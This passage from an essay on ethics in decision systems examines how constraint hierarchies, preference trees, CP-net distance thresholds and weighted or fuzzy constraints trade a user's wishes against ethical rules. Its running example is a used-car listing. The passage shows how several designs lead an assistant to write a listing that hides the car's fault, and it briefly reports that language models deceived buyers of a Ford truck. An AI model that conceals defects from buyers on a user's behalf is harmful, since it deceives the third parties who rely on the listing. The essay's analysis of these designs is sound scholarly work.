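A strict order between levels leaves open how to combine constraints within a level. Researchers have proposed several methods, which they call comparators. They differ in what makes one outcome better than another at the first level where the two differ:

- Locally-better: the outcome has a smaller error on at least one constraint and no larger error on any other.
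- Weighted-sum-better: the outcome has a smaller total error, after multiplying each error by a weight.
- Worst-case-better: the outcome's largest error is smaller.
- Least-squares-better: the sum of the squares of its errors is smaller.

Bistarelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a company that wants to promote a sales representative. A degree is required. At level 1, candidates should have at least five years of experience and sell at least a million dollars' worth of goods a year. At level 2, they should be able to sell at least 20 of the company's products. Both candidates have a degree, and each error is the proportion by which the candidate falls short:

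| Level | Target | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years of experience | 2.9 (error 0.42) | 3 (error 0.40) |
| 1 | $1,000,000 in sales | $700,000 (error 0.30) | $690,000 (error 0.31) |
| 2 | 20 products | 30 (error 0) | 2 (error 0.90) |

Under locally-better, A and B are incomparable because B has more experience and A has higher sales, so both are solutions. Weighted-sum-better with equal weights adds up the errors at level 1, which gives 0.72 for A and 0.71 for B, so B gets the promotion. The other two comparators also favour B. The company gets a sales manager who can sell two of its products, because of a difference of 0.01 at the level above.

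The company wanted the number of products to help decide between candidates with similar experience and sales, and these two are about as similar as candidates get. But a hierarchy moves down a level only when errors are exactly equal, so similarity has no effect. Ethical rules that come in degrees have the same problem. If an assistant measures how fully each listing describes a fault, a trivial difference in completeness will override any preference the user has between the listings.

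A fifth comparator, regionally-better, comes closer to the company's intention. As Barták explains, it moves down to the next level when two outcomes are incomparable under locally-better. A then wins easily at level 2. The choice of comparator can therefore change who is promoted, even when the levels are the same.

The choice of comparator also affects how a burden is shared. In another problem from the University of Washington, two quantities should each be zero under weak constraints, but stronger constraints require them to add up to four. Suppose they are hours of building noise for two neighbours. If any noise counts as one violation, locally-better gives all four hours to one neighbour, because that spares the other completely. Weighted-sum-better with equal weights allows any division, since the total is always four. Least-squares-better gives each neighbour two hours. People who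 disagree about these answers disagree about fairness, so choosing a comparator is partly an ethical decision.

This limits Rawls's point about weights. A lexical order avoids weights only if each level contains a single principle or principles that never conflict. Giving every rule its own level would remove the need for weights, but it would require us to believe, for example, that the smallest breach of honesty is worse than the largest breach of privacy, or the reverse.

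Locally-better needs no weights, but it leaves many outcomes unranked. In *Constraint Hierarchies in Constraint Logic Programming Languages*, Bouzoubaa considers it too weak to identify the solutions users expect, and describes a program that can instead count how many constraints each outcome satisfies at each level. In a system that puts ethics first, however, it may be useful to have several outcomes that no other outcome beats ethically, because the user can then choose between them.

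### Lexicographic orders and preference trees

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* defines a lexicographic preference over bundles of two goods. Bundle A is better than bundle B if it contains more of good 1, or if it contains the same amount of good 1 and more of good 2, so no amount of good 2 can make up for a loss of good 1. To put ethics first, we replace good 1 with an outcome's ethical rank and good 2 with its place in the user's preferences.

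The economist Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function can represent such a preference when both goods vary continuously. Each amount of good 1 would need its own interval of utility numbers, to leave room for different amounts of good 2. These intervals can't overlap, so each would contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are more possible amounts of good 1 than there are fractions, so the intervals can't all fit. The problem doesn't arise for four car listings, because we can number them from 4 down to 1. With finitely many outcomes, large enough weights can also produce the same ranking as strict priority.

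Suppose the ethical rank records only whether an outcome is in the permitted set. DL and DP then tie for first place, and OP and OL tie for second. The user's preferences break both ties, which gives the order DL, DP, OL, OP. The system chooses DL, as the filter did. But if the website's form has no field for defects, only OP and OL are available. Both are forbidden, so they tie, and the system chooses OL, the listing that hides the fault and oversells the car, because the user prefers it. When every available outcome is forbidden, a lexicographic rule with only two ethical ranks lets the user's preferences alone decide.

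A lexicographic preference tree allows finer distinctions. The most important feature is at the top of the tree, and each of its values leads to a branch with the next most important feature. The order of importance and the preferred values may differ between branches. The ethical ordering for the car listing has disclosure at the top, with D preferred to O. The preferred tone is lively on the D branch and plain on the O branch.

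To compare two outcomes, a program starts at the top of the tree and follows the branches until it reaches a feature on which the outcomes differ. The outcome with the preferred value for that feature ranks higher. With twenty features, this takes at most twenty steps. A full tree for twenty yes/no features would have over a million nodes, so the tree is compact only if many branches can share the same contents.

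Trees require more information from the user than CP-nets do. The seller hasn't indicated whether hiding the fault matters more than the tone, but a tree must have one of the two at the top. With disclosure at the top, the seller's ranking is OL, OP, DL, DP, and with tone at the top, it is OL, DL, OP, DP. One solution is to consider every lexicographic ranking consistent with the user's statements. *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (2024) develops preference languages based on lexicographic models and an algorithm for deciding whether a set of statements is consistent.

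A tree can also combine ethics with the user's wishes feature by feature. In the car example, the top of the tree can follow ethics, which ranks D above O. On the D branch, the user chooses the tone. The O branch follows ethics again, which ranks a plain tone above a lively one. This tree gives DL, DP, OP, OL for the seller who likes lively listings, and DP, DL, OP, OL for the more scrupulous seller who dislikes sales talk. Both sellers get the tone they want in an honest listing, and a lively listing that conceals the fault ranks last for both.

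### How much say the user keeps

The results are very different if the full ethical ordering takes priority. It ranks DL, DP, OP and OL without ties, so it decides all six pairs and the user's preferences have no effect. A user can rank the four listings without ties in 24 ways, and all of them lead to DL. The scrupulous seller wants a plain honest listing, which is permitted, but gets a lively honest one because the ethical ordering ranks it slightly higher.

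Rawls anticipated this problem. In a lexical order, later principles apply only if the earlier ones are limited in scope and set definite requirements that people can fulfil. Equal liberty can come first because a society can satisfy it and then turn to other matters. If the principle of utility came first, it would make every later principle "otiose", because maximizing total welfare never leaves room for them to apply.

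A coarser ethical ordering, with more ties, gives the user more say. Suppose a listing has twenty yes/no features, only three of which matter ethically. Even if the ethical ordering strictly ranks all eight combinations of those three, each combination still covers 131,072 outcomes that tie ethically, and the user's preferences can settle the choice among them. Strict priority for ethics isn't oppressive in that case, but it becomes so when the ethical ordering takes every small effect into account, because hardly any two outcomes then tie.

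Coarse orderings hide ethical differences. Suppose one listing describes a serious oil leak and the likely cost of repair, and another mentions only "some oil use". If the rule requires only that the listing mention the fault, both pass and rank equally. The seller will choose the vaguer one. A system that maximizes the user's preferences within the permitted set will therefore tend to produce the least candid listing that still counts as honest. The language models that deceived buyers of the used Ford truck often relied on similar methods.

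Adding another ethical rank would separate the two descriptions of the leak, but each new rank also takes some choices away from the user. Defenders of a coarse ordering can reply that an assistant should not enforce every ethical difference. A dull honest listing may be slightly worse for buyers than a lively one, but the seller is entitled to write it. The description of the leak is different because buyers rely on it. This suggests making the ordering fine where other people's interests are at stake and coarse where the choice properly belongs to the user. It also suggests ranking the forbidden outcomes in detail, as the combined tree does, because that takes no choices away from the user as long as a permitted outcome is available.

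Rossi expects ethical theories to leave some actions incomparable. If the user's preferences decide those cases too, one pair at a time, the resulting ranking can be circular. Suppose the seller has a service record that shows the previous owner's name and phone number. The seller could publish it as it is, publish it with the number blacked out, or leave it out. Blacking out the number is ethically better than publishing it, since the buyer learns just as much about the car. Leaving out the record protects the previous owner's privacy but tells the buyer less, so suppose that ethics leaves it incomparable with the other two options. The seller finds blacking out the number tedious, and would rather publish the full record than leave it out, and rather leave it out than black out the number. These preferences decide the two incomparable pairs, while ethics ranks blacking out the number above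 publishing the full record, so every option ranks below another one.

Regionally-better can produce the same circle, because it also moves down a level when outcomes are incomparable. One solution is to let lower criteria break only exact ties, which leaves incomparable outcomes incomparable. Another is to remove every option that is ethically worse than an available alternative and then let the user choose from the rest. This rules out publishing the full record, and the seller then chooses to omit the record entirely. With this method, an option nobody picks can still affect the choice. If the seller could not black out the number, publishing the full record would remain an option after the first step, and the seller would choose it. This is defensible, though it may look inconsistent, because publishing someone's phone number is harder to justify when it would be easy to hide.

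## The view that preferences may stand if they are close enough to ethics

On this view, the system measures how far the user's preferences as a whole are from the ethical ordering and overrides them only if the distance is too large. This is more lenient than giving the full ethical ordering strict priority, where even a slight ethical difference overrides what the user wants.

### Sen's ranking of rankings

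A moral view usually ranks actions or outcomes. The economist Amartya Sen suggested in *Choice, Orderings and Morality* (1974), and again in *Rational Fools* (1977), that it can also rank the preference rankings a person might have, from more to less moral. Such a meta-ranking can describe, for example, a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but wishes they preferred abstaining.

Sen's motivating case was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners separately decide whether to confess. Here are three sets of preferences that each prisoner might have:

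| Preferences | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | only I confess | neither confesses | both confess | only the other confesses |
| Assurance | neither confesses | only I confess | both confess | only the other confesses |
| Other-regarding | neither confesses | only the other confesses | only I confess | both confess |

Prisoners with selfish preferences each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. Both therefore confess and get their third choice, although they would have got their second if both had stayed silent. Prisoners with assurance preferences stay silent if they trust each other to do the same, and those with other-regarding preferences stay silent in any case. Sen pointed out that if two selfish prisoners both act as if they had assurance or other-regarding preferences, they do better even by their actual preferences. A moral view might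 therefore rank other-regarding preferences first, assurance preferences second and selfish ones last.

The philosopher Kurt Baier objected in 1977 that Sen's proposal does not resolve the prisoner's dilemma. Prisoners who really have the selfish preferences still gain by confessing, and prisoners who really have one of the other sets of preferences were never in the dilemma. Sen replied the same year that a ranking of rankings can express moral judgements about what people want, even if it gives selfish prisoners no new reason to stay silent.

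A measure of distance turns a single ethical ordering into a meta-ranking, in which a person's preferences count as more moral the closer they are to that ordering. Suppose we take the other-regarding preferences as the ethical standard and count the pairs of outcomes that each of the other sets ranks the opposite way. Assurance preferences reverse two pairs and selfish preferences reverse three, which agrees with Sen's order. But these distances are a poor guide to behaviour. Assurance preferences differ from the selfish ones in only one pair and from the other-regarding ones in two. Yet prisoners who trust each other stay silent if they have either assurance or other-regarding preferences, and confess if they have selfish ones.

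### The two-threshold procedure

Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable made this view into a procedure in 2018. It uses one CP-net for the user's preferences and another for the ethical priorities. As Rossi and Mattei describe it, the system does the following:

1. It measures the distance between the two CP-nets.
2. If the distance is within a first threshold, it follows the user's preferences alone.
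3. If not, it goes down the user's ranking until it reaches a satisfactory compromise. A second threshold, on the distance between decisions, determines what counts as satisfactory.

In *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues mention a driver who wants to go as fast as possible and run over certain small animals. The first test should detect that this driver's preferences are too far from society's.

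For the car listing, the distance between the user's net and the ethical net is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, by a measure explained below. If the first threshold is 0.8, the assistant writes OL, the lively listing that hides the fault. If the threshold is 0.5, the assistant starts at OL and looks for a compromise.

The result depends on how the assistant measures the distance between two outcomes. It can count how many places an outcome is below the best one in the ethical ordering, which gives 0 for DL, 1 for DP, 2 for OP and 3 for OL. If the second threshold is one place, OL fails. The next candidates are DL and OP, which the user hasn't ranked against each other, and only DL passes. The assistant can instead count the features on which an outcome differs from the ethical best (the Hamming distance). OL differs from DL only in disclosure, so its distance is 1, the same as for DP. With a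 threshold of one feature, the assistant accepts OL immediately, even though it is the worst listing in the ethical ordering.

Going down the user's ranking can also take a long time. Suppose a listing has twenty independent yes/no features and only honest listings are acceptable. If the program treats disclosure as the user's most important feature, it tries 524,288 dishonest listings before reaching an honest one. If it treats disclosure as the least important, the second listing it tries is honest. Both orderings lead to the same compromise, so a sensible program would fix disclosure at D and then find the user's favourite honest listing in a single sweep.

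It isn't obvious how lenient the procedure is meant to be. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* holds that ethical principles should override preferences when the two conflict. That is compatible with the thresholds only if a small disagreement doesn't count as a conflict. In *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, Rossi and Loreggia (2019) say the resulting decision complies with the ethical principles and is close enough to the user's preferences. On this description, the decision may depart somewhat from the user's preferences but not from the ethical principles, which is almost the strict view. The seller would then get DL, whereas the procedure with a loose first threshold gives OL.

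According to Loreggia and colleagues, the procedure can find a trade-off that makes decisions ethical without making them significantly worse by the user's own preferences. This is encouraging for users, but it depends on the thresholds, because if they are loose enough, the user's favourite nearly always passes and the user loses little or nothing. To judge the procedure, we would also need to know how often it accepts a decision that ethics forbids.

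### Counting the pairs that two rankings reverse

The usual measure of distance between two total orders is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs of outcomes that they rank in opposite ways. CP-nets usually leave some pairs unranked, so Loreggia and colleagues use a version with a penalty p. A pair adds:

- 0 if both rankings order it the same way, or if it is incomparable in both
- 1 if the rankings order it in opposite ways
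- p if one ranking orders it and the other leaves it incomparable

They then divide the total by the number of pairs that at least one of the rankings orders. The result is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for opposite ones. For the car listing, with p = 0.5, the six pairs give:

| Pair | User prefers | Ethics prefers | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL and DP | DL | DL | 0 |
| DL and OP | neither (incomparable) | DL | 0.5 |
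| DL and OL | OL | DL | 1 |
| DP and OP | OP | DP | 1 |
| DP and OL | OL | DP | 1 |
| OP and OL | OL | OP | 1 |

The total is 4.5. Ethics orders all six pairs, so the distance is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

The penalty p has to be at least 0.5 because a distance should satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose one person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and a third has not ranked them. The first two are at distance 1 from each other, and each is at distance p from the third. The route through the third person has length 2p, which is less than 1 if p is less than 0.5. Loreggia and colleagues also require p to be less than 1, so that leaving a pair unranked adds less to the distance than reversing it. For the car listing, the distance is (4 + p)/6, so it must lie between 0.75 and about 0.83.

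With p = 0.5, the distance can be interpreted as the chance that the seller picks the ethically worse listing when only two remain and every pair is equally likely. The seller picks the preferred one, or tosses a coin when there is no preference. Here the chance is 0.75. If the seller told us that hiding the fault matters more than the tone, the distance would rise to 5/6, and if the tone matters more, it would fall to 4/6. The average of these two values is 0.75.

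### Estimating the distance from the tables

Counting reversed pairs is impractical for a listing with twenty features, and there is probably no fast method that always works. Loreggia and colleagues show that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even decide whether the distance between two CP-nets is zero. They therefore propose two approximations, O-CPD and I-CPD, that can be computed from the tables.

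O-CPD requires an order of the features in which no feature depends on a later one in either net. The method uses this order to turn each partial order into a total order. As in a lexicographic preference tree, the first feature on which two outcomes differ decides which ranks higher. O-CPD is then the share of all pairs that the two total orders reverse. With m yes/no features:

O-CPD = (number of reversed pairs) / (2^(m−1) × (2^m − 1))

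The denominator is the total number of pairs. In the ethical net for the car listing, tone depends on disclosure, so disclosure has to come first. The user's total order is then OL, OP, DL, DP, and the ethical one is DL, DP, OP, OL. The two orders disagree on every pair except DL and DP, so O-CPD is 5/6. This exceeds the exact distance of 0.75 because the method assumes that the user cares more about hiding the fault than about the tone. With a first threshold of 0.8, the user could have OL under the exact distance, but under O-CPD the assistant would have to look for a compromise.

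A program doesn't need to write out the total orders. It first gives each feature the same parents in both nets by copying rows. In the user's net, the tone table gets two identical rows, one for D and one for O. Each row that differs between the nets then adds the following number of reversed pairs:

2^(f + (m−1) − k)

Here f is the number of features that come later in the order and k is the number of parents. The row for disclosure has f = 1 and k = 0, so it adds 2² = 4 pairs. The row for tone when the listing omits the fault has f = 0 and k = 1, so it adds 2⁰ = 1 pair. The remaining row is the same in both nets, so the total is 5 out of 6, as before. A feature's weight doubles with each step towards the front of the order. If neither net has arrows, a disagreement about the first feature accounts for more than half of the maximum.

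I-CPD doesn't need a common order. It replaces f with the number of features that depend directly on the given feature, so a disagreement counts for more if other preferences depend on that feature. It then divides the total by the largest possible total, but the printed formula for this maximum adds one term per feature, even if the feature's table has several rows. For the car listing, the differing rows add up to 5 and the printed maximum is also 5. I-CPD is therefore 1, the score for opposite rankings, although both nets prefer a lively tone in an honest listing. If the two nets really were opposites, the score would be 6/5. Adding one term per row fixes this and gives 5/6 for the car listing. The error makes no difference if no feature has parents, because each table then has a single row.

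O-CPD also applies to voting, which could help if several people have to agree on the ethical net. Each member of a panel could write a CP-net, and the panel could then vote on one feature at a time, using the rows that match its earlier decisions. Loreggia and colleagues prove that the winner under this procedure is the best outcome of the net with the smallest total O-CPD from the members' nets.

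### How well the approximations work

Loreggia and colleagues generated 1,000 random CP-nets for each number of features from two to nine. With nine features, computing the exact distance took about 33 seconds per pair of nets, and computing the approximations took 27 milliseconds. The researchers also tested whether the approximations correctly identified which of two nets was closer to a third. Among nets with a common order of features, O-CPD was wrong in about 9 percent of cases and I-CPD in about 13 percent. Both were more accurate than simple comparisons that only record which table rows match.

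The researchers report an average error of no more than 10 percent in the distance itself. As printed, their formula for this error doesn't take absolute values, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, and individual errors may be larger.

The main concern for the two-threshold procedure is whether an approximation puts a net on the correct side of the threshold. Random nets test this poorly. Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018) found in *CPMETRIC* that the distances between random nets cluster in the middle of the scale, with very few near 0 or 1. A sensible first threshold would presumably be low, where the tests include few examples. Real preferences also don't differ from ethical rules at random. Many sellers would agree with ethics about nearly everything except the one feature that costs them money.

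CPMetric is a neural network that learns to predict the distance between two CP-nets. It takes each net as two matrices, one for the arrows and one for the tables. Two encoders compress the nets, and further layers estimate the distance. The researchers trained it on pairs of random nets with known distances. With seven features, its average error was about 0.025, compared with 0.037 for I-CPD, and it took 0.14 milliseconds instead of 4.65. However, Loreggia and colleagues later found that it was worse than I-CPD at telling which of two nets was closer to a third. With seven features, it was right about 85 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for I-CPD. They suggest that the reason may be the training, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. Two small errors in opposite directions can put two nets in the wrong order.

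The network is also unlikely to help with a listing of twenty features. Its matrix for the tables has a column for every combination of values of the other features, so it would have more than ten million entries. The training data would be hard to produce because they require exact distances. The network also can't explain its estimate, and being able to explain a result is one of the main reasons for writing ethics as a CP-net. With O-CPD, a reviewer can see which rows differ and how much each one adds to the distance.

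In 2018, Minyi Li and Borhan Kazimipour published an efficient algorithm for computing the distance between lexicographic preference trees. Loreggia and colleagues mention it as related work. Full trees rank every pair of options, so this distance needs no penalty for incomparable pairs, but it depends on which feature is at the top of the seller's tree. For the car listing, the distance from ethics is 5/6 if disclosure is at the top and 4/6 if tone is.

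### Why a short distance can hide a serious conflict

Faster or more accurate measurement doesn't help if distance is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a listing has ten independent yes/no features, including disclosure, tone, length and the order of the photographs. The user's net matches the ethical net on every feature except disclosure, where the user wants to omit the fault. If disclosure comes last in the order of features, O-CPD is 1/1023, or about 0.001. This user would be close enough to ethics under almost any threshold, so the assistant would write the user's favourite listing, which hides the fault.

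If disclosure comes first, the same disagreement gives 512/1023, or just over one half. With only two features, it gives 1/3 or 2/3. Loreggia and colleagues acknowledge that O-CPD depends on the order. When no feature depends on another, the nets don't determine which order is right, so a programmer's arbitrary choice can decide whether the assistant deceives buyers.

The exact Kendall tau distance doesn't depend on the order of features. With p = 0.5, a seller who disagrees with ethics only about disclosing the fault is at a distance of 0.5 when there are two features and about 0.25 when there are ten. The distance would be the same if the seller disagreed only about the order of the photographs. With ten features, a second seller, who always wants to disclose the fault but disagrees about the length and the photographs, is at a distance of about 0.37, so the measure puts the dishonest seller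 closer to ethics than the honest one. Any threshold that lets the honest seller choose the length and the photographs also lets the dishonest seller hide the fault.

One might reply that ethics has no view on the order of photographs, so the ethical net shouldn't include it. This would help, but the measures compare nets with the same features, and Loreggia and colleagues leave nets with different features to future work. It would also not be enough, because the problem arises even in the four-outcome example. Consider two sellers who would both disclose the fault in a lively listing, where the sales talk makes up for it, and omit it from a plain one. The first prefers a lively tone and the second a plain one:

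| Ranking | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Distance from ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seller | DL | OL | OP | DP | 3/6 |
| Second seller | OP | DP | DL | OL | 3/6 |
| Ethics | DL | DP | OP | OL | 0 |

The first seller's favourite is the best listing in the ethical ordering, and the second seller's favourite is forbidden. Both sellers' preferences are the same distance from the ethical ordering, so no threshold can allow the first seller's choice and block the second's.

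The distance also treats every departure from the ethical ordering alike, whichever direction it takes. The seller who always discloses faults and dislikes sales talk wants nothing that ethics forbids, but is at a distance of 0.25 because the measure counts the preference for a plain tone against them.

The best defence of the view is that the assistant may act for the same person many times, and the person's favourite won't always be available. The distance accounts for this because it estimates how often the seller and ethics would disagree if only two listings were available. But an assistant that is about to write a listing knows which listings are available, so it can check whether the seller's choice is bad without estimating how often the seller would choose badly.

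An average over pairs is more useful when the system can't check each decision. In the hiring committee example, the members will make the choices themselves, and measuring how far their preferences are from the guidelines could show whether they need supervision. But a committee that agreed with the guidelines on everything except discrimination could still get a low distance score.

Someone also has to choose the thresholds, and it is hard to say what a distance of 0.2 or 0.3 means ethically. Rossi and Mattei ask who should decide the ethical boundary, given that values differ between cultures and change over time. They also describe a film recommender that learns from examples what children may watch and has an adjustable setting for how much these limits count against the predicted rating. Parents could try a setting and see which films it lets through. Someone setting a threshold on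 the distance between CP-nets could similarly check the worst choice it allows, which would quickly reveal the problem in the ten-feature listing.

### Possible repairs

One fix is to give more weight to the top of the user's ranking, since the user will usually get one of the first few choices. In the extreme version, only pairs that include the user's favourite count. The two sellers who were at the same distance now have different distances. In the ethical ranking, nothing is above the first seller's favourite, so that seller's distance is 0. Two of the three other listings are above the second seller's favourite, so that seller's distance is 2/3.

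With ten independent features, however, the weighting makes almost no difference. The dishonest seller's favourite listing hides the fault and is otherwise ideal. Of the 1,023 other listings, the ethical net ranks only one above this favourite, the same listing with the fault disclosed. It ranks 511 below the favourite and leaves 511 incomparable with it, so the weighted distance is still about 0.25. This happens because the ethical net contains no statement that disclosure matters most, and no way of weighting pairs can supply that judgement.

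Another repair is to compare only the outcomes that would be chosen. In *Constrained CP-nets Similarity*, Alkhiri and Mouhoub consider nets with constraints that rule out some combinations of values. One of their measures is the Hamming distance between the best available outcomes of the two nets. If a net has several best outcomes, they average the distance over all pairs. This measure has the advantage of taking account of which outcomes are available, but finding the best outcomes under constraints can take exponential time.

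The Hamming distance has the same problem here as in the second threshold. The user's favourite, OL, differs from the ethical best, DL, in one feature, and so does the scrupulous seller's favourite, DP. Hiding a fault therefore counts the same as choosing a plain tone. If the short character limit rules out DL, the best ethical listing becomes DP, and the user's distance from ethics rises from 1 to 2 even though the user still chooses OL.

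Ordering the features by ethical importance and using O-CPD solves this problem. With ten independent features and disclosure first, a disagreement about disclosure gives a distance of at least 512/1023, while disagreements about all nine other features together give only 511/1023. A threshold of one half therefore stops every user who wants to hide the fault and nobody else. Disclosure can come first only if it doesn't depend on any other feature.

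But this threshold only tests whether the user's disclosure table agrees with the ethical one, and a program could compare the two tables directly. If a second ethical feature, such as the previous owner's privacy, comes next in the order, the threshold has to be about one quarter to protect it. A user who agrees with ethics on both features then passes, whatever they prefer on the other eight. The distance threshold is therefore an indirect way to impose a strict order of priority.

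Applying the second threshold to every decision has a similar effect. The assistant would then never write a listing just because the user's preferences are close to ethics on the whole. It would give the user their favourite among the outcomes near enough to the ethical best, and these outcomes form a permitted set. If "near enough" means at most one place below the top, the set contains DL and DP, so every seller gets the same listing as with the filter on the strict view. The assistant would still tolerate small disagreements, but its tolerance would now depend on how far down the ethical ordering the permitted set extends.

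## The view that ethics can sometimes give way

Under strict priority, an ethical rule applies however much the user would gain by breaking it. The most permissive view holds that some gains or circumstances justify breaking it. One version weighs ethics and preferences on a common scale. Another keeps the rule but allows exceptions depending on the situation.

### Soft constraints

Instead of allowing or forbidding a combination of values, as a hard constraint does, a soft constraint gives it a degree of satisfaction or a cost. An outcome can therefore break an ethical rule and still be the best choice overall. Loreggia and colleagues describe the general form, which consists of a set of values, with a worst and a best, and two operations. One operation combines the values that an outcome gets from different constraints. The other compares two combined values and returns the better one.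 Hard constraints are a special case:

| Kind of constraint | Values | Combine by | Better value | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | false or true | "and" | true | false | true |
| Fuzzy | scores from 0 to 1 | taking the minimum | the higher | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted | costs from 0 upwards | adding | the lower | infinity | 0 |

The values may also be partially ordered, so some outcomes can't be compared. Loreggia and colleagues point out that soft constraints can represent any partial order, whereas CP-nets can represent only some.

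For the car listing, suppose that omitting the fault is worth 3 to the seller and a lively tone is worth 1. With weighted constraints, we record these as a cost of 3 for disclosing the fault and a cost of 1 for a plain tone. Omitting the fault has an ethical cost of w. The total costs are:

- DL: 3
- DP: 4
- OP: w + 1
- OL: w

The assistant chooses the option with the lowest total. It writes OL and hides the fault if w is less than 3, and writes DL if w is more than 3. The two options tie when w is exactly 3.

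The value of w at which the choice flips depends on the other options. The short character limit rules out DL, so the best honest listing is DP, with a loss of 4. An assistant with w = 3.5 is therefore honest on most websites but hides the fault on this one, because being honest here also means giving up the seller's lively tone.

Other rules can also affect whether the assistant discloses a fault. Suppose a rule against overselling adds a penalty of 2 for talking up a car while concealing its fault. OL's total penalty is then w + 2, so the dishonest listing with the lowest penalty is OP, at w + 1. Without a character limit, the assistant now switches to disclosing the fault when w passes 2 instead of 3. At w = 2.5, the rule against overselling therefore makes the assistant disclose the fault, although the rule doesn't require disclosure.

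Loreggia and colleagues consider weighted constraints the natural way to model utilitarianism, because maximizing utility can easily be restated as minimizing costs. The arithmetic matches, but a utilitarian has to set w equal to the harm that the omission does to the buyer and everyone else, in the same units as the seller's gain. If hiding the fault lets the seller charge $600 more, the buyer loses $600 and may also break down on the motorway. As long as a dollar matters equally to both, w is at least as large as the seller's gain, and the assistant should disclose the fault. That result could change if the seller were much poorer, which some people would consider an objection to utilitarianism and others an objection to the rule.

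### When only the worst score counts

Fuzzy constraints judge an outcome by its lowest score. Loreggia and colleagues say that they suit safety-critical applications, and that they capture the idea that one ethical violation should affect the quality of the whole option. Suppose the listings get these scores:

| Constraint | DL | DP | OP | OL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the fault | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
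| Don't talk up a car while concealing its fault | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Use a lively tone (user) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Omit the fault (user) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest score | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both honest listings beat both dishonest ones, and no improvement in tone can make up for the 0.2. But DL and DP tie, so the seller's wish for a lively tone has no effect. OP and OL also tie, so overselling the car makes a listing no worse once it hides the fault.

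Comparing the second-lowest scores when the lowest are equal, and so on, breaks ties and gives DL, DP, OP, OL, the same as the ethical ordering. The result still depends on the scores. If the seller's need to hide the fault were so great that disclosing it scored 0.1, both dishonest listings would win. Fuzzy constraints prevent small benefits from adding up to outweigh a serious wrong, but they don't give ethics priority over an equally serious wish.

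### How a large weight reproduces strict priority

Weighing and strict priority can also lead to the same choices. Suppose the user's values run from 0 to 10, and any two outcomes that differ ethically differ by at least 1. The system multiplies the ethical difference by a weight and compares the result with the difference in value to the user. At most, the ethically worse outcome is worth 10 more to the user than the better one. A weight above 10 always outweighs that difference, so it gives the same choices as strict priority. If ethical differences can be as small as 0.1, the weight has to be above 100.

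Several levels of priority need larger weights. If yes/no rules rank above the same user's wishes, the lowest rule could have a weight of 11. The next rule must outweigh that rule and the user's wishes together, which total 21, so it could have a weight of 22. The third must exceed 43, so it could have a weight of 44, and the weights keep doubling. With twenty rules, the top one has a weight of nearly 5.8 million.

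This equivalence requires that the user's values have a fixed upper limit and that the system know the outcome of each choice. If the seller can claim that hiding the fault is worth 30, a weight of 11 no longer protects the buyer. If outcomes are uncertain, a small enough probability of harm can reduce an ethical difference below any fixed minimum.

When both conditions hold, people who favour weighing and people who favour strict priority may agree about every choice, but they disagree about whether the weight should be large enough to rule out exceptions.

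### Systems with an adjustable weight

Researchers built systems with such a weight before today's language models existed. *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) used a contextual bandit, a learning system that is repeatedly given a context, chooses an action and receives a reward. In the film recommender, the context is the viewer's profile, the action is a recommendation, and the reward is the viewer's rating. The system learns one policy from the examples of what children may watch and another from the ratings. Rossi and Mattei describe the adjustable setting as a blend of the two policies that the system's designer controls.

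Whoever benefits from breaking a rule shouldn't decide how much the rule counts. Leaving the setting to the designer makes sense for films, because a child would probably set the limits to zero. The seller of the car would likewise set w to zero.

Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, extended the approach to sequences of actions in the game Pac-Man. The ethical rule was not to eat ghosts, and Pac-Man could still do well while following it. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), the system learned this rule from demonstrations of the desired behaviour and learned a separate policy for getting a high score. A bandit algorithm then combined the two.

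The size of the weight matters, as the game's scoring illustrates. Pac-Man gets 10 points for a dot, 500 for clearing all the dots and 200 for eating a frightened ghost. With a penalty of 150 per ghost, Pac-Man would still gain 50 points by eating one, so a system that maximized the total would go on eating ghosts. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) tested a weighted sum on the same "vegan" version of the game and got Pac-Man to leave the ghosts alone. The conflict is mild, though, because a player can earn plenty of points in other ways. A harder test would be a seller who can get a good price only by hiding the fault.

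### Learning the weights from people's choices

Researchers have recently tried to learn the weights instead of asking a designer to set them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that people in a society largely agree about what each value means but weight the values differently. People compare two courses of behaviour and say which better serves each value and which they prefer overall. From their answers, the algorithm learns a scoring function for each value, sorts people into groups, and finds weights for each group.

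One test involves firefighters who care about professionalism, meaning standard good practice, and proximity, meaning saving lives at all costs. The researchers measure success by counting the pairs of behaviours that a group's weights rank in the same order as its members do. This is similar to the Kendall tau distance, except that the distance counts pairs ranked in a different order. The weights matched about 97 percent of the comparisons, against 92 percent for an earlier algorithm. In a driving task with three values, the figures were 91 and 89 percent.

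The researchers tested the algorithm on 15 simulated firefighters and 28 simulated drivers, each of which they had given a set of weights. The algorithm can evidently recover weights that exist. The tests don't show whether real people's values work this way, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that they do.

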